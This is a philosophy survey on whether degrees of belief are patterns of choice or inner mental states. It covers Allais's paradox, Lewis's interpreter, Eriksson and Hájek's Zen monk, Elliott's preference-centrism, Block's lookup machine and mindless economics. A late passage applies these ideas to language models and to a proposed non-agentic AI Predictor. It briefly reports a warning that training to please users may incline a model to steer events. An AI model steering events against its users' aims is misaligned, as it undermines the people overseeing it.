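| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
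|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because ten chances of $5 million look better than eleven chances of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. If we give "nothing" a utility of 0, preferring A to B implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), while preferring D to C implies that it is smaller. Giving the tickets other probabilities does not remove the conflict, because both comparisons change in the same way.

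A mentalist can still say that these people have a credence of 0.01 in drawing ticket 1, since they know how the lottery works. A behaviourist needs a theory that fits their choices better than Savage's, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people multiply values by "decision weights" instead of probabilities. But this theory makes it harder to work out credences from choices, because a weight of 0.05 on ticket 1 might come from a credence of 0.01 and a habit of exaggerating small chances, or from a credence of 0.05 and no such habit.

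Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways to rescue the theorems, one of which is to say that people roughly obey the axioms and so roughly have the credences that fit. They object that prospect theory and its relatives are just as abstract and predict choices better. They add that everybody already knew the things expected utility theory does get right, such as that people stake more on what they are surer of.

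One could also hold that if our preferences obeyed the axioms, the resulting probabilities would be our credences. But nobody has evidence about people with such preferences, and obeying the axioms would not guarantee this result anyway. Imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. His preferences would still give us the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow. A behaviourist will say the story is impossible, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that this is a further claim about how beliefs and preferences connect, which the theorem does not supply.

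The remaining option is to define credences as whatever numbers the theorem yields. On that definition, most people have no credences, and the advice to maximise expected utility is empty, since anyone with credences follows it automatically. This is a serious objection if "credence" is supposed to mean confidence in the ordinary sense. An economist who only wants a compact summary of some orderly choices can accept these consequences.

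Weaker theorems may reduce the problem. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that decision theorists can relax some idealisations and keep a recognisably similar theory. His 2017 theorem covers "frequently irrational agents", who may have incoherent credences and need to maximise expected utility only over a limited class of gambles. Such theorems extend the method to more people, but those people must still choose consistently over some gambles.

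### Lewis's interpreter

David Lewis thought that choices alone could never settle what a person believes. In his 1974 version of the interpreter's thought experiment, the physical facts about the agent, Karl, include everything he does and would do. Lewis used the experiment to ask how physical facts could make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, rather than to propose a practical method.

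The interpreter works under two main constraints. The first is rationalisation. If Karl raises his arm, the interpreter should credit him with beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do. Lewis hoped to spell this out with expected utility. The second is charity, under which the interpreter should favour beliefs and desires that are reasonable "for one who has lived the life that he has lived". In the trader's case, credences of 0.25 and 0.5 both satisfy rationalisation, but charity favours 0.25 because the trader has read the forecast and has rent to pay. An interpreter who chose 0.5 would have to explain why the trader ignored the forecast and why his rent didn't matter to him.

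Elliott uses a numerical example to show why Lewis needed charity. Suppose three possibilities differ only in something that Karl will never observe or affect, such as the number of moons of a planet in a distant galaxy. On one interpretation, he gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 6 and 9. On another, the credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and the utilities are 7, 7 and 5. Both interpretations give the three possibilities a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average utility of 7, so Karl would act identically whatever evidence he received. Only a judgement about what it is reasonable to believe and care about can rule out one of the interpretations.

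Lewis's theory tolerates some irrationality. As Elliott explains, Lewis came to define a belief by the role that a physical state typically plays. If a brain state usually follows seeing a grey sky and usually leads people to carry umbrellas, then Karl has the corresponding belief when he is in that state, even if he leaves his umbrella at home. The theory also has to fit typical people only approximately. Meacham and Weisberg would reply that typical people make the choices in Allais's problem. Whether that matters depends on how close the approximation has to be, which Lewis did not quantify.

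Elliott argues that knowing what Karl would choose from many different menus would not reveal his actual preferences, because people change their beliefs when their options change. This is a problem for a behaviourist who hopes to rely on such choices instead of charity. Suppose Karl picks a Thai restaurant over an Italian one and an Indian one. To find out which he ranks second, we could let him discover that the Thai restaurant has closed. But he might take the closure as a sign that the whole street is in decline, and go to the Indian restaurant only because it is in another part of town. His second choice would then reflect beliefs he did not have when he made the first.

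Eriksson and Hájek object that what counts as a charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter. Suppose Karla buys a lottery ticket every week. An interpreter who loves gambling will think it reasonable to enjoy the suspense, and will suppose that Karla knows the odds. One who cares only about money can make sense of her purchases only by supposing that she greatly overestimates her chances. Both are trying to be charitable, but they give her very different credences. Lewis appealed to what "we" would find reasonable, which works only to the extent that we agree. To avoid the objection, he would need a standard of reasonableness that does not depend on the interpreter.

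### A trilemma for interpretationists

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue that the part of the programme that relies on decision theory also fails. They assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, and that the interpreter succeeds only if the physical facts and the constraints lead to that fact. They find that every existing theorem leaves too many interpretations open, requires too much of the agent, or relies on information that the physical facts do not provide.

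Lewis and Donald Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. A proposition's utility is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's axioms are less demanding than Savage's and do not require Karla to rank impossible acts. But her ranking then fixes only the product of each proposition's probability and utility, not the two values separately. Suppose she expects one of three things to happen at work this year.

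| | Probability (first interpretation) | Utility (first) | Probability (second interpretation) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 2/3 |
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

The products are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 on both interpretations, and both give the same ranking of every piece of news. On both, for example, the news that she will be either promoted or dismissed is exactly as welcome to her as the news that nothing will change. But on the first interpretation she thinks no change is more likely than promotion, and on the second she thinks promotion is more likely. Davidson compared this kind of leftover indeterminacy to the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison fails here because switching temperature scales never changes which of two days is hotter.

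Savage's theorem gives a unique answer but demands too much. Even a recent version by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu requires two acts that each have the same consequence in every state. Suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity. She would have to rank an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. If having beliefs required such preferences, hardly anyone would have beliefs.

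Other theorists obtain a unique answer by adding information. Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by the agent's confidence in them, which he does not derive from preferences. This suits a mentalist, but the interpreter is supposed to work out Karla's confidence from physical facts. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Someone might prefer to learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine, rather than that if dinner is beef there will be beer. We can offer this person a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, no choice we could offer would reveal how they rank the two conditionals.

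If Karla's manager has told her that promotions are rare, a charitable interpreter might conclude that she doesn't expect one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter cannot work out what it is reasonable for her to believe without already knowing what she believed before and how she understood her evidence. This is a good objection to an interpreter who first derives beliefs from preferences and then applies charity. It is weaker against Lewis as Elliott presents him, because that interpreter compares complete interpretations, which already include her earlier beliefs, and picks the best overall. This proposal may work, but only with a standard that nobody has yet stated, since Lewis said little about what makes an interpretation reasonable and Elliott accepts that we still need a physical account of what someone's evidence is.

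The trilemma affects only interpretationists who hold that there is a fact about what Karla believes. Behaviourists do not need such a fact, and neither does Daniel Dennett on Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's reading, since he holds that we project beliefs onto what is basically a physical system when we find it useful to treat it as having them.

### Charity towards animals and machines

An interpreter can often judge what is reasonable for a person by imagining herself in that person's place, which is much harder with a pigeon. Suppose a pigeon has pecked a red key 1,000 times and received grain 700 times. On almost any view of learning, it should expect grain about 70% of the time, and since pigeons have to eat, we can assume it wants grain. Charity here means supposing that the bird learns well from its experience and wants what its species needs. It is less clear which proposition the interpreter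 should assign a credence of 0.7. The bird might expect grain from this key, from any red key or from anything red in this box. All three fit its history equally well, though an experimenter could distinguish some of them by moving the key or changing its colour.

Davidson's version of interpretation cannot be applied to a pigeon, because his interpreter begins by observing which sentences an agent would prefer to be true. But a language model produces sentences, and a researcher can ask it to choose between them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention that this procedure is difficult even with people, since someone may pick a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. A language model may also pick a sentence just because similar sentences often followed similar prompts in its training text.

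It is also unclear what a language model's evidence is. Suppose a model gives a high output probability to the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. If its training text was evidence about the world, a charitable interpreter might say that the model trusted unreliable sources and has a mistaken belief about the wall. If the text was only evidence about what people write, the model may have an accurate expectation about sentences and no opinion about the wall. The model's outputs and training are the same in both cases. People's evidence is rarely this unclear, because they observe the world as well as read about it.

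The model's desires are no easier to identify. It might want to predict text, to satisfy the user or to achieve whatever goal the prompt describes, and each of these desires could produce the same answer when combined with different credences. If it replies that it is unsure, it may have a middling credence, or a high credence and a strong aversion to making mistakes. Asking it to choose from different menus has the drawback that Elliott found with Karl. The menu is part of the prompt, and the prompt is evidence, so changing the menu also changes the model's evidence.

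Lewis's appeal to typical agents does not help much either. We can call Karl's behaviour odd because billions of other people have similar brains and behave differently. But copies of a language model share all their parameters, so if one copy is irrational in some respect, the others are too. Comparing the model with other models requires a way to tell when two differently built networks are in the same state.

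Instead of asking what we would find reasonable, an interpreter could assume only that a system is good at what its training rewarded, which its developers usually know. But suppose they had trained a program to predict the market trader's prices for tickets on rain, and it did so perfectly. Its success would not show whether it had learned to treat rain as unlikely and money as more valuable in the rain, or to treat rain as an even chance and money as equally valuable whether or not it rains.

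## Imagined agents whose beliefs and choices come apart

The market trader and the librarian have different credences but make the same choices. Other imagined cases include people whose bets misrepresent their credences and a man who has credences but no preferences. These cases come from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) had already described the reverse case, a machine that behaves just as a thinking person would but has no thoughts.

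### Misleading bets and missing preferences

De Finetti defined a person's credence as the price she puts on a ticket. Eriksson and Hájek use each of their cases to attack a different assumption behind that definition.

The owner of a football team thinks her team has a 30% chance of winning on Saturday, but she pays 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the team wins, because a lower price would feel disloyal. Her case is a counterexample to the assumption that the price a person will pay for a bet depends only on her credence and the value of the prize. A puritan who is 70% sure it will rain refuses every bet because she thinks gambling is a sin. On de Finetti's definition, she has no credence in rain, because there is no price at which she would bet on it.

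The insomniac's case is an objection to the assumption that offering someone a bet leaves their belief unchanged. Suppose he thinks he has a 50% chance of being asleep by midnight. If he held a ticket that paid £100 if he was asleep by then, he would lie awake thinking about the money, and his chance would drop to 10%. He knows this, so he will pay at most £10 for the ticket. That price matches his chance of falling asleep if he has the ticket, but it is a poor guide to what he believed before anyone offered him one.

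Behaviourists can deal with these three people by looking at other choices as well as bets. The puritan still takes an umbrella, and the team owner may decline to book a hotel for the final. Savage's theorem uses preferences among acts of every kind, so it covers such choices.

Eriksson and Hájek's best-known character is a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things but confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2. Ramsey's formula for credence divides by the difference in utility between a gamble's two prizes. For the monk that difference is always zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

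Eriksson and Hájek also object that the betting definition makes explanations empty. We might say that a woman paid $70 for a ticket on rain because she was 70% sure of rain. But if being 70% sure is just being willing to pay $70, we have said only that she paid because she was willing to pay. A behaviourist could reply with an example that Block takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that brittleness is just the fact of breaking easily and not a cause of breaking. Knowing that a glass is brittle is still useful, because we can then expect other knocks to break it. Similarly, knowing that the woman's credence in rain is 0.7 helps us connect her buying the ticket with her carrying an umbrella, and predict whether she will cancel a picnic. That is enough for behaviourists like Thoma, who make no claims about the causes of choice. But the objection succeeds against anyone who defines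 credence as betting and also wants it to cause bets.

### Elliott's defence of preference

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) defends a family of views he calls preference-centrism. On these views, guiding preferences is one of the main things credences do, we can't say what a credence is without mentioning this role, and the role has a unique part in explaining why we can measure credences with numbers.

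He agrees that the monk refutes one claim, that an agent's preferences at a given time always settle its credences at that time. He imagines two monks, Zee, who is 90% sure that the mountain is Everest, and Zed, who is 60% sure. Both are indifferent about everything, so their preferences are identical and a theorist cannot use them to recover the difference in credence.

Some philosophers reply that such a monk is impossible, since anyone would prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this reply does not help, because people with ordinary preferences, such as Karla, raise the same problem. Karla's ranking of news about her job fitted two different sets of probabilities. To exclude all such people, theorists have to add the axioms that are hardest to believe, such as Savage's requirement that people rank impossible acts.

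Elliott also doubts that the famous defenders of preference ever made the claim that the monk example refutes. Ramsey described beliefs as causes of preferences in 1926. Savage accepted that people who break his axioms still have beliefs, and one of those axioms excludes anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes. The statistician Peter Walley wrote that beliefs must come with dispositions to behave in certain ways, but that "there may be more to them than that".

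These authors still need to explain how Zee differs from Zed. Lewis's interpreter could consider what each monk would choose after learning something new, but both monks would stay indifferent whatever they learned. If they have also had the same upbringing and evidence, charity gives the interpreter no reason to assign them different credences. Elliott therefore considers what they would choose if their credences stayed the same and they began to care about something.

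Suppose both monks come to value a cup of tea at 1, a biscuit at 0.75 and nothing at 0. We offer each a choice between a biscuit for certain and a gamble that gives him tea if the mountain is Everest and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.9 to Zee, so he takes it. It is worth only 0.6 to Zed, so he takes the biscuit.

Elliott develops the idea with a transparent robot called Robo, built to follow something like expected utility theory. Its head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", and its behaviour depends on the states of both. Engineers keep "bel" in one state, put "des" into every possible state in turn, and record the resulting preferences. They then look for the set of credences that would produce the same collection of preferences. Two different sets of credences may produce some of the same preferences, as Zee's and Zed's do when neither monk cares about anything,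 but Elliott expects the whole collections to differ.

This works only if outcomes have the same value in every state, an assumption the market trader broke. Suppose "des" can also hold desires that make everything worth six times as much if the mountain is Everest. Zed's credence of 0.6 combined with those desires produces the same choices as Zee's credence of 0.9 combined with ordinary desires, because (0.6 × 6)/0.4 and 0.9/0.1 both equal 9. If "des" can hold desires of every such kind, the two credences produce identical collections, and the engineers cannot tell which one "bel" contains. They would need other information, such as what evidence put "bel" into its current state.

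Elliott's full account includes other roles too. He takes several from the philosopher David Christensen, who pointed out that confidence can affect behaviour without any weighing of pros and cons. Someone may come across well because she is sure that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. Credences also respond to evidence. To show how preference can matter most without being sufficient, Elliott imagines three roles worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and counts a state as a credence only if it scores at least 4. A state can reach 4 only by filling the three-point role and at least one of the others.

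He gives two reasons for treating preference as the three-point role. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there is one, we still conclude that the child believes in the werewolf. He also thinks preference best explains why one credence can be twice as strong as another. He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree with the second reason because they derive the numbers from comparisons of confidence, as in the example of the die.

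Elliott says that his view is not behaviourist, and he is right, because his test requires something inside the agent to stay the same while the desires change. If Zee suddenly longed to climb Everest, he might also look harder at the mountain and change his mind about which one it was. An observer who saw only his choices could not separate the new desire from the new belief. A behaviourist might describe the fixed state in physiological terms and avoid calling it a belief. Block considers a similar move for intelligence and expects many readers to think that it concedes too much. A behaviourist who made the move for credence would concede nearly everything, since the account would then depend on an inner state that helps to cause choices.

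A behaviourist can instead say that the monks have no credences. An economist loses nothing by accepting this, because the monks will never make a choice that needs explaining. But it means that Zee and Zed do not differ in how sure they are about the mountain, which is hard to believe when both men see it and have opinions about its name.

### Credence without a definition

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept. Theories of rational belief and decision rest on it but don't define it in other terms, much as set theory leaves "set" undefined. On this view, all their imagined agents make sense. The team owner's price is a misleading symptom of her credence, and the monk has credences with no outward symptoms. He presumably wouldn't even answer a question about the mountain, since he doesn't prefer answering to staying silent.

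Primitivism works well for people because we already know that people have credences, and we can check one symptom of a credence against another. If the team owner tells a friend that her team will probably lose, and we know how loyal she is, we can reasonably trust the remark over her bet.

Primitivism offers much less guidance about an unfamiliar system. Suppose a program places bets that fit a credence of 0.7 in rain, but puts the chance of rain at 40% when a user asks. A primitivist has no rule for deciding whether to trust the bets or the answer, or whether the program has a credence at all. Physicists were in a somewhat similar position when they measured temperature before they knew what it was, but they could assume that everything they measured had a temperature. Elliott's account suggests a definite test, which is to look for a state that would guide different choices under different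 desires. Primitivists could use this test too, if they treated it as evidence of credence and not as a definition of it.

### Block's machine

Block wanted to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He was arguing against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to any typed message is intelligent. That view was inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

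Block imagines programmers who list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They store in a machine only those that read as conversations in which one party, modelled on his Aunt Bertha, always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could pass for Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

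No one could build such a machine from ordinary materials. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replies that we can still conceive of an unintelligent machine with the capacity to respond sensibly, which should be impossible if intelligence simply is that capacity.

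Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition that the system must avoid exponential growth in search. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the related point that the table is finite but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that Dennett's condition concerns how the machine works inside, so anyone who adopts it has given up behaviourism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a behaviourist can exclude the machine without looking inside it, but would have to find a fault in the behaviour of every such machine, including one whose stored replies were written to avoid such faults.

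A much smaller lookup table raises the same problem for credence. A theorist could work out the umbrella woman's probability for rain from her choices between a bet on rain and bets on sequences of coin tosses. We could write down those choices and give the list to a machine that only looks up the right line. The theorist would get the same probability, about 0.7, from the machine's choices. The machine would need an infinite list to satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but the woman has no complete ranking of that kind either.

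A theorem about preferences cannot exclude the list, because its axioms depend only on the ranking, not on whether the ranking comes from thought or from a sheet of paper. A condition on where the ranking came from would exclude the list, but it would not be a condition on preferences.

A mentalist can exclude the list by examining how the choices come about. When the woman hears a better forecast, her credence in rain falls, and her choices about tickets, umbrellas and picnics change together. Nothing in the list represents how likely rain is, so someone would have to rewrite each affected line separately. The programmers could write a list for every possible sequence of evidence, but 20 barometer readings with ten possible values each would need 10²⁰ lists. Elliott's test also excludes the list, because each line records only the joint result of the woman's credences and desires, so nobody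 can change the desires while keeping the credences.

Mentalists can still accept that beings without brains like ours have credences. Block accepts that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently. He requires only a certain "richness" of processing, though he cannot say exactly what that is. He also describes a harder case for functionalists, a robot that contains a complete description of someone's psychology and uses it to work out what that person would do. The robot's calculations include the person's 0.7 credence in rain, which changes with the evidence in the right way. Block doubts that the robot has the thoughts it describes, but admits that his argument is incomplete.

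### Predictors and stored answers

Neither thought experiment was about present-day AI, so applying them to it takes some interpretation. The closest thing to the monk is a system that makes predictions but ranks no outcome above another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a system and set out its requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor would assign probabilities to statements about the world from a fixed body of data. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that it has "no stake" in what happens. An earlier version of the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also limits the system's actions to computing probabilistic answers.

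The design also deals with the uncertainty about what a language model's training text is evidence of. It would record most text in the form "this source claimed that the Great Wall of China is visible from space", and treat whether the wall is visible from space as a separate question. A probability of 0.1 that it is visible would then be about the wall, not about what people write about it.

If the Predictor works as intended, it has no preferences, so a strict behaviourist has to say that it has no credences, even if it is right about the weather every day. Elliott's test is more favourable to the idea that the Predictor has credences. Bengio and colleagues would place the Predictor inside separate code that decides what to do with its answers, for example by withholding any that seem too likely to cause harm. Engineers could connect the same Predictor to a program that protects crops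 from frost or to one that schedules outdoor concerts. Its 0.7 probability of rain would then lead to different choices depending on what the surrounding program was built to achieve, much as one state of Robo's "bel" leads to different choices when combined with different states of "des".

This test alone would be too easy to pass. A printed almanac that gives a 70% chance of rain also guides farmers and concert organisers to different choices, but nobody thinks the almanac is 70% sure. Even if we gave it all three points for guiding choices, it would need another point from Elliott's remaining roles, and its number does not respond to evidence. The Predictor's numbers would respond to the evidence in its data and in the question, so it has a better claim to having degrees of belief.

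A language model is less like the monk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes a model trained only to predict text as having no goals, but Bengio and colleagues warn that learning to imitate people may give a model something like human drives, and that further training to please users makes it more inclined to steer events.

Some critics think that language models are closer to Block's machine. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that they are not just lookup tables. One of his examples is a network that Li and colleagues trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. The researchers removed a quarter of the possible lines of play from the training data and tested the network on ordinary games. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, about the same rate as for a network trained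 on the full range of games. A table of stored positions would have no entries for many of the games in the test.

A defender of the table view can reply that a model might match a new input to the most similar one it has stored. A translation program that has stored "kitten" might detect the letters that "kitty" shares with it and give the same French word for both. Yetman answers that such a program has to represent the features it compares, so it is no longer just a table. He does not claim that these representations are beliefs, and the Othello result is not evidence that the network is more or less sure of anything.

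A model that is not just a lookup table can still have memorised particular answers. If a user asks about the chance of rain in London in November, "about 70%" may be a stored phrase, like a line given to Aunt Bertha. The figure would be more like a credence if it rose when the user mentioned a falling barometer and the model's advice about umbrellas and picnics changed with it.

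## Arguments from the way sciences use beliefs and preferences

Economists use probabilities and utilities to predict what people choose. Behaviourists and mentalists both claim that this practice supports their view.

### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economists have no need to mention minds at all. They were replying to behavioural economists, who want to put more psychology into economic theory, and to neuroeconomists, who want to use facts about the brain. Dietrich and List find three claims in their article:

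- The only evidence economists should use to test a theory is what people choose.
- If two theories have the same implications for what people choose, they are the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity, such as expected utility.

The claim about equivalent theories applies to the market trader. An economist can predict his prices equally well by assigning him the librarian's credence and utilities, so for Gul and Pesendorfer the two descriptions are the same theory written in different ways. Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that Gul and Pesendorfer treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and take preferring an option to mean that one would choose it if given the opportunity.

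This position protects economics from criticism based on results from other fields. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, a comment on the article, endorses the underlying observation that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two fields are about different things. For example, a brain scan showing that shoppers never multiply probabilities by utilities would not refute a theory that only predicts what they buy. Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer on the related ground that economics is mainly about markets, where economists can ignore the oddities of individual shoppers. Moscati replies that this does not help us interpret the many models of individual choice that economists have produced over roughly the last forty years.

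Some of those models do not fit the position well. A firm may prefer that it and its rival both keep their prices high rather than both cut them, but it cannot choose either outcome, because each depends partly on the rival. Preferences like this are common in game theory, the study of such interdependent decisions. Critics cited by Moscati say that even the model of temptation that Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001 includes preferences between situations that nobody can choose. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no procedure for eliciting choices could reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the firm would choose high prices if it could decide for both companies. But nobody observes that choice, so an economist who relies on it needs some other reason to think the firm would make it.

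Guala, in *Preferences*, objects that we cannot infer a person's preferences from a choice without knowing what they believe. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes that it is closed. Since we also need to know their preferences to infer their beliefs, Guala concludes that the behaviourist's method is circular. This does not follow, because Ramsey and Savage showed how to work out both together from a larger pattern of choices, though their methods fail for people like the trader.

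### Accepting what the best theories include

Dietrich and List think that economists who accept the three claims are repeating a mistake that linguists and psychologists have already corrected. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield wanted his colleagues to discard words like "mind" and "ideas", and to show that they could study language using only the sounds speakers make. Noam Chomsky's 1959 critique of the psychologist B. F. Skinner helped to end this approach. If children learned grammar by random trial and error, they would make every kind of mistake, but in fact they hardly ever make some kinds. Chomsky explained this by proposing that children have an innate capacity for processing language, which nobody can observe directly.

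Dietrich and List's own argument for mentalism has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making include functions that play the role of beliefs or preferences.
2. In any normal science, researchers should provisionally treat as real whatever their best theories include, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally treat beliefs and preferences as real. In their argument, a theory includes something if every acceptable interpretation on which the theory is true contains that thing. The standard theory of particle physics included the Higgs boson in this sense long before anyone detected one. Likewise, expected utility theory cannot be true of the woman with the umbrella unless something corresponds to its probability function. Physicists who accept a theory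 that includes quarks do not usually investigate separately whether quarks exist, and Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to act differently.

Moscati objects that Dietrich and List's argument makes every construct in decision theory real by fiat. That seems unfair, because the argument covers only the best theories, and physicists reason about quarks in much the same way. His more serious objection is that the argument assumes the best theories all include preferences, when some respectable theories do not. Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer model people as following simple rules, such as taking the first umbrella that is cheap enough. A shopper can follow that rule without a utility function or probabilities. Dietrich and List themselves cite these theories as serious rivals when they criticise the demand that every theory describe people as maximising something. If one of these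 rivals turned out to be the best theory, the argument's first premise would be false.

### From a function in a model to a state in the agent

Even if all three premises are true, whatever corresponds to the probability function might not be a state inside the agent. In mechanics, a wedding ring's centre of mass is in the middle of the hole, where there is no gold. The centre of mass is real enough to help us predict how the ring will move, but it is a fact about how the whole ring is arranged, not one of its parts. A behaviourist can say that the woman's 0.7 is real in the same way, as a fact about the whole pattern of her choices.

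Dietrich and List consider a similar objection and reply that whatever plays the role of a belief or a preference is, provisionally, a mental state. But "role" can mean two things. The number 0.7 plays the role of a belief in the economist's calculation because the economist multiplies utilities by it. This leaves open whether anything in the woman plays the role of a belief in the other sense, by responding to a grey sky and combining with her dislike of getting wet. An economist could use the same 0.7 to predict the choices of the machine that looks up the woman's choices on a list, although nothing in the machine responds and combines in this way.

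Dietrich and List can answer this because they let economists use evidence of any kind. The best theory of the machine must then also fit what we find when we open it, and that theory describes a list. The strength of the argument for real beliefs therefore depends on how wide a range of evidence a theory with beliefs fits better than its rivals do.

If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it believes there is food there and wants to eat. If the owner lets it smell food in the living room instead, we can predict that it will go there, because its belief has changed but its desire has not. A description of the cat's neurons would be harder to adjust. Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to replace their theories with neuroscience. But they say this supports a "brainless economics",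 which leaves out neuroscience but keeps beliefs and desires, rather than a mindless one, which leaves out both.

### The polite dinner guest

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to argue that different explanations can fit the same choices. A host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple. The guest would take the largest at home, but politely takes the medium one. When the host offers only the medium and small apples, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest chooses the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small one over the medium the second time.

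An economist could explain this in several ways. The guest may follow a rule against taking the biggest apple, or may want the host's approval. We can add an explanation that depends on a credence. The guest may be fairly sure that the host wants the biggest apple, and be leaving it for him. All three explanations predict the same two choices. Dietrich and List argue that one can still be right and the others wrong, because they attribute different mental processes to the guest. The explanations also lead us to expect different answers if we ask the guest for reasons, and may lead us to expect different choices in new situations. If nobody could find out who had taken which apple, a guest who wanted approval would take the biggest. If the host mentioned that he was allergic to apples, a guest who had been leaving the biggest for him would take it. A guest who followed the rule would take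 the medium apple in both cases.

But a behaviourist can accept these tests, since they only involve more choices. Gul and Pesendorfer equate theories that agree about all choices, and these three theories disagree about some. Sen's guest is a good reason not to identify preferences with the few choices that an economist has observed. The trader and the librarian are a harder case for the behaviourist, because no bet for money distinguishes them.

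Peter Wakker, whom Dietrich and List quote, gives economists a practical reason to care which explanation is correct. He accepts that a model can misdescribe how people decide and still predict their choices in a limited set of known problems. But he thinks a model that also gets the process right is better suited to unforeseen problems. For example, an economist who knows that the guest wants approval can guess how the guest will behave at an unattended buffet.

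### Describing choices and giving advice

Decision theory also has a normative use, to work out what people ought to choose. Okasha argues that mentalism is the better interpretation when we use the theory to describe people, but that we cannot do without behaviourism when we use it to prescribe. Dietrich and List also favour mentalism for the descriptive use. Okasha's claim about the normative use is more surprising, since behaviourism seems to make the advice to maximise expected utility empty.

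One argument for behaviourism is that mentalists find it hard to say why anyone should maximise expected utility rather than follow some other rule. Suppose utility measures how strongly a woman wants something, and a weekend at home has a utility of 5 for her. A weekend at the coast has a utility of 11 if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, and she thinks the two equally likely. The trip has an expected utility of 5.5, so she would maximise expected utility by going. She might reasonably ask why she should risk a miserable weekend for a slightly higher average.

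A behaviourist does not have to answer her. If she would rather stay at home, the behaviourist can give home a utility of 6 and leave the other numbers unchanged. The advice is then only to have preferences that obey the axioms, for example by not ranking options in a circle. This advice has some use, because people often break the axioms, but it is undemanding. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed by Buchak (2009), José Luis Bermúdez objects that this advice cannot settle what someone should do in a new situation. A person who had just read a very reliable forecast of sunshine could obey every axiom while acting as if rain were certain.

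Another of Bermúdez's arguments would undermine any division like Okasha's. He distinguishes three uses of decision theory: guiding our own decisions, assessing other people's, and explaining or predicting what people do. He argues that no single interpretation of the theory serves all three, and that the uses are so closely connected that an interpretation that fails at one fails at the others. Buchak accepts most of the first claim but doubts the second. We can criticise someone for overlooking an option, even though she could hardly have deliberated about it. Assessing a decision can therefore depend on facts that could not have guided it, which suggests that different uses can have different interpretations.

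### Thoma's case against mental preferences

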